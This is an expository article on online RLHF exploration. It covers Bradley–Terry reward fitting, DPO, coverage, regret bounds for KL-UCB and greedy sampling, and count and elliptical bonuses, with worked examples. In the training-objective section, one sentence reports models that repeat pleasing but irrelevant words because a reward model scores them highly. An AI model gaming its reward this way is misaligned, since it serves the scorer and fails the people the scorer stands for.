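# Exploration bonuses and optimism in online RLHF: why tabular and linear algorithms do not transfer to large language models

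## What is online learning from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a function that scores responses, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. In offline RLHF, they collect all the comparisons before training starts, while in online RLHF they keep collecting comparisons of the model's latest responses as it changes. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers using online RLHF have to decide which responses are worth showing to a person.

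The theory of such decisions comes from reinforcement learning, whose vocabulary is easy to learn with text generation as an example.

### Text generation as a decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of acting step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward for each action in each state, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The horizon H is the number of steps in one run, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that run.

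For a language model, the starting state is the prompt, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" The actions are tokens, the words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary. If the model picks "The", the next state is the prompt followed by "The", and this continues until the model picks a special token that ends the response. Each state is therefore the prompt plus the tokens so far. A language model is already a policy, because it outputs a probability for every possible next token in each state. The probability that policy π returns the whole response y to the prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

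In text generation, adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text, so the transitions are deterministic and known in advance, and only the reward is unknown. By contrast, a robot that pushes a cup may or may not knock it over, and a learning algorithm has to discover the odds by trial. For text, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the end token the score of the finished response and every earlier token a reward of zero. The horizon in that setup is indefinite because the response stops whenever the end token comes up. Theorists more often fix the horizon H, as Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) do in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, a paper on exploration for language models.

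If nothing random happens between tokens and no reward arrives before the end, the problem can be described without individual steps, as a contextual bandit. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a context and takes one action. Here the context is the prompt and the action is a whole response. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this as an MDP with H = 1, and *CPGD* (2025), a paper on stabilising the training of language models, lists the token-level and response-level versions as the two common formulations. Both describe the same probabilities, but the difficulty comes from the number of steps in the first and the number of possible actions in the second. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a response of 100 tokens is either 100 choices among 50,000 tokens or a single choice among roughly 10^470 responses.

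Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q\** that the usual pipeline mixes the bandit and token-level views. It fits the reward as if a response were one action, then runs a reinforcement learning algorithm that works token by token. Formulas are shorter in the bandit view.

### From comparisons to a reward

Nobody observes the reward of a response directly. What an annotator supplies is a choice between two responses, and a statistical model has to connect that choice to a reward. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response y to prompt x has some true reward r⋆(x, y), and that the chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

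P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r⋆(x, y₁) − r⋆(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which gives 50% when the two rewards are equal. A reward gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, so the worse response wins more than a quarter of the time. A gap of 5 gives about 99.3%, so the worse response wins roughly once in 150 comparisons. Going from a gap of 0 to 1 raises the probability by 23 points, but going from 5 to 6 raises it only from 99.3% to 99.8%. Because the curve is nearly flat at large gaps, telling a large gap from a slightly larger one takes many labels.

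The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has a single score, which is a fairly strong claim about people. It rules out cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), which a mixed group of raters sometimes has. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) treats Bradley–Terry as a special case of a general preference model that needs no underlying reward.

Given a dataset D of prompts with a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l, developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood. They look for the function r under which the observed choices are most probable, which is the r that minimises

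L(r) = − Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

with the sum running over the dataset. Suppose that D held one pair with 100 labels, 73 of them for the first response. The best-fitting gap would be log(73/27), about 0.99. If all 100 labels went to the first response, no finite gap would be best, because the likelihood would keep creeping up as the gap grew. Theorists avoid this by bounding the reward in advance. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, for instance, restrict it to an interval from 0 to r_max.

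Real datasets almost never contain 100 labels for one pair. The reward model is usually a neural network that starts as a copy of the language model, with one extra layer that outputs a single number, so training on one label also changes the scores of responses that no one has compared. This generalisation makes the method practical, but it also makes it hard to tell how well the data determine any particular response's score.

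The formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt and subtracting 3 from the reward of every response to another leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. No number of comparisons can therefore rule out a shift c(x) that depends only on the prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent when they differ by such a shift. They state a lemma that equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal policy under the training objective below, so the ambiguity is harmless for training.

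Exploration requires a baseline for reward, because the uncertainty of a response's reward is defined only relative to one. Li and Yan subtract the average reward of a second policy, which they call the calibration policy. The choice of this policy affects which comparisons an algorithm seeks.

### The training objective and its solution

Pushing the fitted reward as high as it will go tends to end badly. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of response it has seen, and Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, describe models that repeat pleasing but irrelevant words because the reward model scores them well. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference model π_ref, which is usually the language model after fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations:

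J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

The expectation is over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as π gives more probability to responses that π_ref rarely produces. The KL coefficient β determines how heavily this divergence is penalised. β is often small. Li and Yan cite 0.01 to 0.02 as the best values reported for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model.

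This objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, J(π) is the average under π of r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). Define

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the average turns it into β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π⋆ ). The first part does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, exactly when π = π⋆. So the optimal policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward over β. A shift c(x) multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor and disappears, which is the lemma about equivalent rewards.

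A prompt with only two possible responses shows the effect of β. Suppose the better response has a reward higher by 1 but a probability of only 1% under π_ref. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 2.7%. With β = 0.1, the reweighting factor is e^10, about 22,000, and the probability rises to 99.6%. At InstructGPT's values, the factor is e^50 or more. With a small β, the best policy may therefore consist largely of responses that the reference model almost never produces, and the learner has to find them before anyone can label them.

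The formula for π⋆ does not by itself yield a trained model, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. The older pipeline approximates π⋆ with a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced, gets around Z(x) by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

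The last term depends only on the prompt. It is just the sort of shift that comparisons cannot detect, so it cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry model, and the maximum-likelihood loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

L_DPO(π) = − Σ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy ranks more wrongly. DPO needs no separate reward model because the policy itself defines an implicit reward, β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). Later researchers could therefore try to add an exploration bonus as a term in the loss.

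### One round of online training

DPO in its original form is offline. The developers sample two responses per prompt from π_ref (or take an existing dataset), collect the labels, and train. The online version repeats a short cycle for T rounds. In round t:

1. A prompt x arrives, and the current policy π_t produces two responses to it.
2. An annotator picks the better one.
3. The labelled pair joins the dataset.
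4. The developers refit on all the data so far, and the result is π_(t+1).

Step 4 can be a DPO update, as in Online DPO. It can also fit an explicit reward model and then update the policy against it, as *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) describes. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) already used this cycle, with acting, comparing and reward fitting running as three simultaneous processes that fed one another.

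The annotator is often a model rather than a human. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a scheme by Guo and colleagues in which a language model picks the preferred response, because human labels at every training step would cost too much. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) simulates the rater with a large reward model trained on real human choices and draws each simulated choice from the Bradley–Terry formula. Experiments with this simulator show how fast an algorithm learns the simulator's preferences when the Bradley–Terry assumption is true by construction.

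Some methods also fall between offline and online learning. Asghari and colleagues compare offline training with a periodic variant, which retrains from scratch after every 400 batches of 64 prompts, and an online variant, which makes a small update after every batch. According to Xiong and colleagues, the teams behind Anthropic's early assistant and Meta's Llama 2 typically collected new comparisons about once a week. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, would call such batched methods only partially online.

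An online dataset changes with the policy, so each improvement makes the next batch more relevant to the responses that matter, whereas an offline dataset contains the responses π_ref tends to produce, however long training lasts. Kim and colleagues prove a version of this advantage for policies that are linear in known features. Let C be a number that grows as the starting model covers the target policy less well. To get within error ε of the target, a learner restricted to samples from the starting model needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case, while online DPO with large enough batches needs about C · log(1/ε). Both bounds include the factor C, which can be enormous, and this is one sign that sampling from the current model (passive exploration) is not always enough.

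To compare online algorithms, theorists add up what each one loses while it learns. The regret after T rounds is

R(T) = Σ [ J(π⋆) − J(π_t) ], summed over t = 1, …, T,

where J uses the true reward. A policy that stays 0.1 below the optimum forever has a regret of 100 after 1,000 rounds and 200 after 2,000; linear growth like this means that the algorithm has stopped improving. If the shortfall in round t is 1/√t instead, the regret after 1,000 rounds is about 62 and the average loss per round keeps falling towards zero. Most guarantees aim for growth of this second kind, in proportion to √T.

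When two different policies supply the two responses, the definition of regret must specify which of them counts. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, use the average shortfall of both, so showing the annotator a poor response adds to the regret even if the label is informative. Xiong and colleagues count only the main policy's shortfall, which leaves the second policy free to explore. Xie and colleagues consider only how good the best of the T policies is. A regret bound for those policies also bounds the shortfall of the best one, because the best is at least as good as the average.

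The two responses need not both come from π_t. Xie and colleagues draw one from the current policy and one from π_ref, while Li and Yan pair the current policy with its predecessor. Asghari and colleagues sample sixteen responses and send the pair on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most for labeling. One of their prompts asks whether a remark about water-rich vegetables expresses a positive or a negative sentiment. The ensemble disagrees least on "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a label on that pair would teach the reward model almost nothing. It disagrees most on "positive" and "Neutral.", where a label would show which classification is preferred.

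However, sixteen samples from the current model will rarely include a good response that the model almost never produces. For small problems, theorists have a more deliberate method, the exploration bonus, which adds reward for whatever is still uncertain. It follows the principle of optimism, which is to act as if the most favourable hypothesis still consistent with the data were true. Whether this method or some substitute works on a language model depends on how it chooses the two responses for the annotator to compare in each round, given the prompt and all the labels so far.

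## When is sampling from the current model not enough?

Most online methods for language models explore passively. They sample both responses from the current model, so new responses come only from its randomness. This works if the starting model sometimes gives good responses. Xie and colleagues constructed a case in which it fails for a number of rounds that grows exponentially in 1/β. More recent papers prove that a very similar method learns fast. These results are compatible, and they differ mostly because of the size of β.

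### A problem with two responses

Xie and colleagues prove that Online DPO can get stuck even with a single prompt and two possible responses. For any β below (log 2)/8, about 0.087, there is a problem of this kind, with a suitable reference model, on which Online DPO fails with constant probability, meaning one that does not shrink as β does. When it fails, every policy it produces for up to ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds stays at least 1/8 short of the best value of J.

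In the proof, the good response has reward 1 and the bad one has reward ½. The reference model returns the good response with probability p = exp(−1/(8β)). The learner chooses between only two policies, π_ref and the optimal policy π⋆, so there is almost nothing to learn.

Online DPO starts from π_ref and draws two responses. Both are the bad response with probability (1 − p)², which is at least 1 − 2p, in which case the annotator compares that response with itself. The implicit reward gap between a response and itself is zero under any policy, so the DPO loss is log 2 for both candidate policies and the label does not help choose between them. The proof breaks the tie in favour of π_ref, so the next round starts from π_ref again. The chance that this continues for 1/(2p) rounds is about 1/e, or 37%.

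The tie-breaking rule matches what happens when developers train a neural network. A loss that is the same for every policy has zero gradient, so a model that starts as π_ref stays there. The result does depend on this rule, because breaking the tie the other way would give the learner the optimal policy.

With β = 0.01, p is e^(−12.5), or about 1 in 268,000, and the limit is about 134,000 rounds. After a tenth of those rounds, there is still a 90% chance that the good response has never appeared. Yet π⋆ almost always returns it, because a reward advantage of ½ multiplies its odds under π_ref by e^50. The best value of J is about 0.875 and π_ref achieves 0.5, so the true shortfall is 3/8. Nearly all of the 134,000 rounds pass before the good response is first compared with the bad one. It wins that comparison 62% of the time, and a single win makes π⋆ fit the data better than π_ref.

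The limit falls quickly as β rises, and at β = 0.02 it is only 259 rounds. Xie and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their language-model experiments. That is outside the proposition's range, and the formula would give fewer than two rounds there, so the proposition can't explain their results. However, β means little without the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards and β by 10 leaves π⋆ unchanged, so a β of 0.1 with a reward gap of 5 produces the same optimal policy as the example.

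The argument also applies to offline DPO and to versions of online DPO that label large batches. The problem is that the data never contain the response that matters, even though they are fresh. This is separate from stale data, a common explanation for why offline DPO does worse than online methods.

### Coverage of the reference model

What the example lacks is coverage: π_ref gives too little probability to a response that a better policy would favour. The usual measure is the concentrability coefficient,

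C_conc = max over policies π in the class, and over responses y, of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x).

It is about 268,000 in the example at β = 0.01.

To see why guarantees for passive methods contain this number, suppose that a learner fits a reward model to responses from π_ref, and let e(y) be its squared error on response y. What matters for a new policy π is the average error on the responses that π returns:

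Σ π(y|x) e(y) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] · e(y) ≤ C_conc · Σ π_ref(y|x) e(y).

The labels only control the last sum, which typically shrinks like 1/n with n labels. Reducing the error under π to a fixed level can therefore take a number of labels proportional to C_conc. In the example, a reward model that assigns the good response ½ instead of 1 is excellent as measured by its average squared error under π_ref, which is p/4, or less than one in a million.

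If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the formula for π⋆ allows a response to be at most exp(r_max/β) times as likely under π⋆ as under π_ref. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.01, that bound is about 10^43. The ratio is also at most 1/π_ref(y|x), because no probability exceeds 1. If π_ref returns some good response 1% of the time, the ratio for that response is at most 100, however small β is. A small β is therefore harmless where π_ref already returns good responses at a reasonable rate.

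The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. A policy that doubles the probability of each token in a 100-token response has a ratio of 2^100, or about 10^30. C_conc is also determined by the worst policy in the class, even if nobody would want that policy, so it can be far too pessimistic about a particular training run.

Xie and colleagues point out that earlier guarantees for passive online methods all depend on some coverage parameter of π_ref. Their algorithm, XPO, adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss. Its guarantee depends instead on coverability, the coverage of the best possible single distribution. In the example, coverability is at most 2, because a distribution that gives each of the two responses probability 1/2 covers every policy.

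### Logarithmic regret with a bonus

The optimistic results start from a property of the KL penalty: a policy's shortfall is exactly β · KL(π ‖ π⋆), which follows from the derivation of π⋆. When two policies differ only slightly, the KL divergence grows with the square of the difference. If the estimated rewards are off by about e, the log-probabilities are off by about e/β, so the divergence is around (e/β)² and the shortfall is around e²/β. Without the penalty, the shortfall would be around e.

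Errors of 1/√t add up to about 62 over 1,000 rounds, as before, but their squares add up to only about 7.5, a sum that grows like log T. However, the quadratic bound is e²/β, which is smaller than e only when e is smaller than β. At β = 0.01, the learner has to know rewards to within 0.01 before the KL penalty speeds up learning.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a theorem. Their algorithm, KL-UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), fits a reward function by least squares, adds an exploration bonus, and plays the policy that would be optimal if the sum were the true reward. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the true reward function is one of N known candidates. The regret is then at most of order

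(1/β) · d_E · log(N·T),

where d_E is the eluder dimension, a measure of how often the candidates can still surprise a learner that has fitted all past data. The learner in this theorem receives a noisy numerical score for each response, although Zhao and colleagues expect the result to extend to comparisons.

So the bound grows linearly in 1/β rather than exponentially. But KL-UCB uses an exploration bonus, so the theorem is not evidence that passive exploration is enough.

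Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, nearly determined how regret grows in the simplest case, with one prompt, K responses and numerical scores. When β is above √(K/T), the regret of KL-UCB is at most about K·log²T/β, and no algorithm can beat K·log T/β in the worst case. When β is below √(K/T), the regret is about √(KT), the same as with no KL penalty. With two responses and β = 0.01, the logarithmic bound applies only after 20,000 rounds. The bounds also grow with K, which makes them useless for text unless the learner can generalise from one response to another.

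With their bonus, we can run KL-UCB by hand on the two-response example, using scores in place of comparisons. The bonus for a response that the learner has tried n times is √(2 log(TK/δ)/n), where δ is the allowed chance of failure, and the total estimate is capped at 1. Both responses start at the cap, so the first policy is π_ref, which returns the bad response. As this repeats, the bad response's estimate falls towards ½ while the good one's stays at 1. The good response becomes more likely than the bad one once the gap between their estimates exceeds β log(1/p), which is 1/8 here. With T = 134,000 and δ = 5%, that takes roughly 220 rounds.

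### Logarithmic regret without a bonus

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* drops the bonus and works directly with comparisons. In each round, the algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from π_ref, fits the reward by maximum likelihood, and moves to the policy that is optimal for the fitted reward. Its regret is also logarithmic in T, but with an extra factor of exp(1/β). (Ji and colleagues list the same bound with the factor exp(2/β)/β.)

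| β | 1/β (KL-UCB's factor) | exp(1/β) (greedy sampling's factor) | ½ · exp(1/(8β)) (rounds for which Online DPO can be stuck) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | outside the proposition's range |
| 0.1 | 10 | 22,000 | outside the proposition's range |
| 0.05 | 20 | 5 × 10^8 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 5 × 10^21 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3 × 10^43 | 134,000 |

With rewards between 0 and 1, each round of greedy sampling adds at most 2 to the regret, so a regret bound above 2T is uninformative. At β = 0.01, the bound for greedy sampling stays above 2T until T reaches roughly 10^43.

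The exponential comes from the proof step that changes which policy the reward error is averaged over. These analyses bound the shortfall by 1/β times the average squared reward error on responses from an intermediate policy, which would be optimal for some reward function between the estimate and the truth. The learner never samples from this policy. In KL-UCB, the bonus keeps the estimate above the truth, and Zhao and colleagues show that the current policy can then replace the intermediate one. The current policy also collects the data, so the reward error on its responses shrinks. Greedy sampling lacks this guarantee, so its proof averages over responses from π_ref instead. This adds a factor of exp(1/β) to the bound, because every candidate policy stays within that factor of π_ref.

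The two-response example suggests that the exponential is not just a weakness of the proof. As long as the current policy is π_ref, drawing one response from the current policy and one from π_ref is the same as drawing both from π_ref. If the learner's candidates are the true reward and a constant reward of ½, the comparisons tie as before, and greedy sampling can take just as long as Online DPO. Some exponential dependence is therefore real, though the exponent might well be smaller than 1/β.

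The same caution applies to the paper's offline theorem. There, poor coverage makes the number of comparisons needed grow as exp(2/β)/β, even if they all come from π_ref.

Its simulations used linear rewards, six responses and β = 1. Greedy sampling did almost as well as the optimistic algorithms, with slightly higher total regret. But at β = 1, under the theorem's assumptions, no candidate policy makes any response more than 2.7 times as likely as π_ref does. That leaves little to explore, so we shouldn't assume the result holds at β = 0.01.

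### Two sampling rules for other penalties

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, extend the analysis to a family of penalties. They replace the KL divergence with the average, under π_ref, of f( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u recovers the KL divergence. They propose two ways to choose responses for comparison under the Bradley–Terry model.

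One algorithm is optimistic. It compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and its bonus measures the remaining uncertainty about the reward gap between two responses. Its regret is at most of order (1/β) · C_f · d_E · log(N·T), where C_f depends on the penalty and equals 1 for KL. Zhao and colleagues had proved a similar bound for feedback given as scores, and this one covers comparisons. In the two-response example, comparing the bad response with itself doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the gap between it and the good response, so the bonus can favour the good response from the second round.

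The other rule avoids the bonus, which takes a lot of computation. It samples a response more often if a small change in its estimated reward would change its probability a lot. With the KL penalty, this means sampling from the current policy, because the derivative of an exponential is the same exponential. In at least half of the rounds, the rule also multiplies the probabilities by exp(r̂) for one draw and exp(−r̂) for the other, where r̂ is the estimated reward, and then normalises them. With rewards between 0 and 1, this makes a response at most e times as likely, so one that π_ref returns once in 268,000 draws would still come up no more than once in about 99,000.

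For this derivative-based rule, Wu and colleagues prove that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/T, again with a factor of 1/β. This doesn't contradict Xie and colleagues' proposition, because the guarantee holds only in the limit of large T with β fixed. It doesn't specify when the 1/T rate begins, which may be only after the ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds that the proposition covers. In simulations with ten responses and linear rewards, the derivative-based rule did better than the optimistic one, and greedy sampling was competitive with both. Wu and colleagues attribute greedy sampling's performance to the randomness that the penalty leaves in the policy. That randomness is enough when good responses are common.

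### When deliberate exploration has something to add

The example can be turned into a rough test. Take a response, or a type of response, that π_ref produces with probability p and whose reward is higher than that of the usual ones by Δ. The optimal policy favours it if p · exp(Δ/β) is above 1, which means Δ > β log(1/p). Passive exploration with two draws per round needs about 1/(2p) rounds to come across it. A response that is worth adopting and still out of reach after T rounds therefore has to satisfy

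log(2T) < log(1/p) < Δ/β.

A response can be worth adopting yet too rare for passive exploration to find in T rounds only if the KL coefficient β is below Δ/log(2T), where Δ is the response's reward advantage. For 100,000 rounds and an advantage of ½, this threshold is about 0.041. At β = 0.1 with the same advantage, any response worth adopting has a probability of at least 1 in 148, and passive exploration would find it in about 75 rounds. The β values of 0.01 to 0.02 reported for InstructGPT fall below the threshold if the relevant reward gaps are around ½ or larger.

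A small β is not sufficient for passive exploration to fail, though, because the test treats p as fixed and training changes it. In the example, the good response starts at 1 in 268,000, with no intermediate improvements leading to it. Suppose instead that there were ten, each with a slightly higher reward, and that each appeared in 29% of responses once the model had learned the one before. The final behaviour would start at about the same probability, since 0.29^10 is about 1 in 240,000, but passive exploration would need only a few draws at each stage. Many things people want from a chatbot, such as a clearer structure or a more suitable length, are probably like this. Xie and colleagues have a harder case in mind, a novel and correct proof, which a model is unlikely to produce by chance. If annotators give no credit for a partly correct proof, there are no intermediate rewards for the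 model to learn from.

The value of deliberate exploration also depends on how much the prompts have in common. If a behavior is useful everywhere, the model can sample it on any prompt, so the whole label budget counts towards finding it. The solution to one particular problem can be found only on that problem, where T may be a handful of rounds, so deliberate exploration could help even at a moderate β.

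All of these bounds count labels and leave out computation. KL-UCB, for instance, assumes a planning oracle, a procedure that returns the optimal policy for any given reward function. Such a procedure is trivial with two responses, but for a language model somebody has to build it. If the only available method is to draw responses from π_ref and filter them, each good response in the example takes about 268,000 draws. The bonus would eliminate most of the labeling, but finding good responses would still require this search.

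## How do exploration bonuses work with counts or known features?

A learner that always picks the action with the best average reward so far can permanently settle on a worse action. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 1 with probability 80% and 0 otherwise, and the learner tries each once. One time in five, the better action gives 0 and the learner never picks it again, losing an average of 0.3 per round.

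Picking a random action now and then fixes this, but the learner keeps taking bad actions even after it has enough data to rule them out. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) bounds the regret of this ε-greedy method by about A^(1/3) · T^(2/3) for A actions and T rounds, and that of an optimistic method by about √(AT). With ten actions and 100,000 rounds, the bounds are roughly 4,600 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

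The optimistic method adds a bonus to each action's average reward, and the bonus is large when the learner has little data about that action. The method is easiest to follow with numerical rewards, but similar bonuses exist for comparisons.

### Why an optimistic choice pays off or teaches something

Let μ(a) be the true average reward of action a and μ̂(a) the average observed so far. Suppose the bonus b(a) is large enough that μ(a) lies within b(a) of μ̂(a) for every action. The learner picks the action a_t with the highest upper bound U(a) = μ̂(a) + b(a). If a⋆ is the best action, then

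μ(a⋆) ≤ U(a⋆) ≤ U(a_t) ≤ μ(a_t) + 2b(a_t).

The middle inequality holds because the learner chose a_t over a⋆, and the outer two hold because the bonuses are large enough. The shortfall in this round is therefore at most 2b(a_t). If b(a_t) is small, the chosen action is nearly as good as the best one. If b(a_t) is large, the action may be poor, but the learner observes a reward for it, which shrinks its bonus.

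Subtracting the bonus instead would give a shortfall of up to 2b(a⋆). That might never shrink, since a pessimistic learner may never try a⋆.

### A bonus from counts

How large does the bonus have to be? Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average can stray from the truth. For n independent rewards between 0 and 1,

P( |μ̂ − μ| ≥ w ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nw²).

Setting the right-hand side to a small probability δ′ and solving for w gives w = √( log(2/δ′) / (2n) ). The learner needs this to hold for all A actions. It also needs it for every number of trials up to T, because the rewards it sees affect when it stops trying an action. That makes AT cases, and allowing each a failure probability of δ/(AT) keeps the total below δ. The bonus is then

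b(a) = √( log(2AT/δ) / (2N(a)) ),

where N(a) counts how often the learner has tried action a. An untried action simply gets the highest possible upper bound, 1. With ten actions, 100,000 rounds and δ = 5%, the bonus is 0.30 after 100 trials, 0.15 after 400 and 0.03 after 10,000.

The regret bound comes from adding up the bonuses of the chosen actions. The sum of 1/√n for n from 1 to N is at most 2√N. The total over all actions is largest when each of the A actions gets T/A trials, which gives 2√(AT). Multiplying this by the logarithmic factor gives the regret bound for the optimistic method. Foster and Rakhlin show that no algorithm can improve on √(AT) by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. Regret is lower on easy problems. In the numerical example, an action that is 0.3 worse than the best can be chosen only while 2b(a) is at least 0.3, which holds for about its first 390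 trials.

Like KL-UCB's bound, this one grows with the number of actions, because a reward for one action says nothing about any other.

### A bonus from known features

Suppose instead that a known function φ turns each prompt and response into a vector of d numbers, with length at most 1, and that the average reward is φ(x, y)ᵀθ⋆ for some unknown vector θ⋆. One observation now bears on every response with similar features. The learner estimates θ⋆ by regularised least squares:

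V = λI + Σ φ_i φ_iᵀ, θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ φ_i r_i,

where the sums run over past rounds and r_i is the reward in round i. The matrix V records how much data there is in each direction of feature space, and the constant λ > 0 makes it invertible before the data cover all directions.

The confidence set is an ellipsoid around the estimate,

{ θ : (θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂) ≤ γ_t² },

which is narrow in directions with a lot of data. The optimistic reward of a response is the largest value of φᵀθ for any θ in this set. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

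φᵀ(θ − θ̂) = (V^(−1/2)φ)ᵀ (V^(1/2)(θ − θ̂)) ≤ √(φᵀV⁻¹φ) · γ_t,

and one point on the ellipsoid's surface achieves equality. So the optimistic reward is exactly φᵀθ̂ + γ_t · √(φᵀV⁻¹φ). The second term is the linear or elliptical bonus, and the square root in it is the width of the response.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, give an explicit radius:

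γ_t = R · √( 2 log( √(det V / det λI) / δ ) ) + √λ · S.

Here R measures the noise in the rewards and S is an upper bound on the length of θ⋆. The first term accounts for the noise, and the second for the bias towards zero that λ introduces. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains θ⋆ in every round. This holds even if the learner chooses each response based on earlier rewards, a case that ordinary confidence intervals do not cover. The radius grows slowly, at most in proportion to √(d log t).

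If φ is one-hot, with a separate coordinate for each action, V is diagonal with entries λ + N(a). The width is then 1/√(λ + N(a)), so the elliptical bonus becomes a count bonus.

### An example with two features

Let the first feature measure how much a response explains and the second how many examples it gives. With λ = 1, a learner that has tried nine responses with φ = (1, 0) has V = diag(10, 1). The widths are:

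| Response | φ | Width |
|---|---|---|
| explanation only | (1, 0) | √(1/10) = 0.32 |
| examples only | (0, 1) | √1 = 1 |
| both | (0.71, 0.71) | √(½ · 1/10 + ½ · 1) = 0.74 |

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, interpret one over the squared width as an effective number of samples. This number is 10 for the first response, 1 for the second (entirely from λ) and 1.8 for the third.

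Suppose the nine rewards gave the estimate θ̂ = (0.6, 0). With γ_t = 1, the upper bounds are 0.92, 1.00 and 1.17, so the learner picks the response with both, even though its estimated reward is only 0.42. If θ⋆ is (0.6, 0.8), this response earns 0.99 on average, and the choice raises the reward immediately. If θ⋆ is (0.6, 0) and there is no noise, the response earns 0.42 as predicted. Its width then falls to 0.60, 0.51 and 0.46 over three trials, after which the learner goes back to the response with only an explanation.

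The learner's first choice depends on the radius γ_t. With R = ½, S = 1 and δ = 5%, the formula of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues gives γ_t ≈ 2.4 rather than 1, and the learner would start with the examples-only response instead.

Trying one response also changes the widths of others. One trial of the examples-only response would cut the mixed response's width from 0.74 to 0.55. One trial of the mixed response itself would cut it only to 0.60, because nearly all of the uncertainty about that response comes from the second feature.

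### Why regret grows as d√T

The learner's shortfall in round t is at most 2γ_t times the width of the response it chose, by the same argument as for counts. What remains is to show that the chosen responses can't stay uncertain for long. With many features, a learner might conceivably keep finding new combinations that it knows little about. The elliptical potential lemma limits how often this can happen. Write u_t for the squared width φ_tᵀV⁻¹φ_t of the response chosen in round t, computed just before the learner observes its reward. With λ = 1, for any sequence of responses at all,

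Σ u_t ≤ 2d · log(1 + T/d).

The proof follows the determinant of V. Adding one observation multiplies it by exactly 1 + u_t. In the example, a trial of the mixed response raises it from 10 to 15.5, a factor of 1 + 0.55. After T rounds, the determinant is the product of all these factors. But the diagonal entries of V add up to at most d + T, and for a given sum the determinant is largest when all d eigenvalues are equal, so it is at most (1 + T/d)^d. Taking logarithms gives

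Σ log(1 + u_t) ≤ d · log(1 + T/d),

and the lemma follows because u_t ≤ 2 log(1 + u_t) whenever u_t is between 0 and 1.

For d = 10, the squared widths add up to at most 92 over 1,000 rounds and at most 184 over 100,000 rounds. The average width is therefore at most 0.30 in the shorter run and 0.04 in the longer one.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again, the sum of T widths is at most √(T · Σ u_t), so

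R(T) ≤ 2γ_T · √( 2dT · log(1 + T/d) ).

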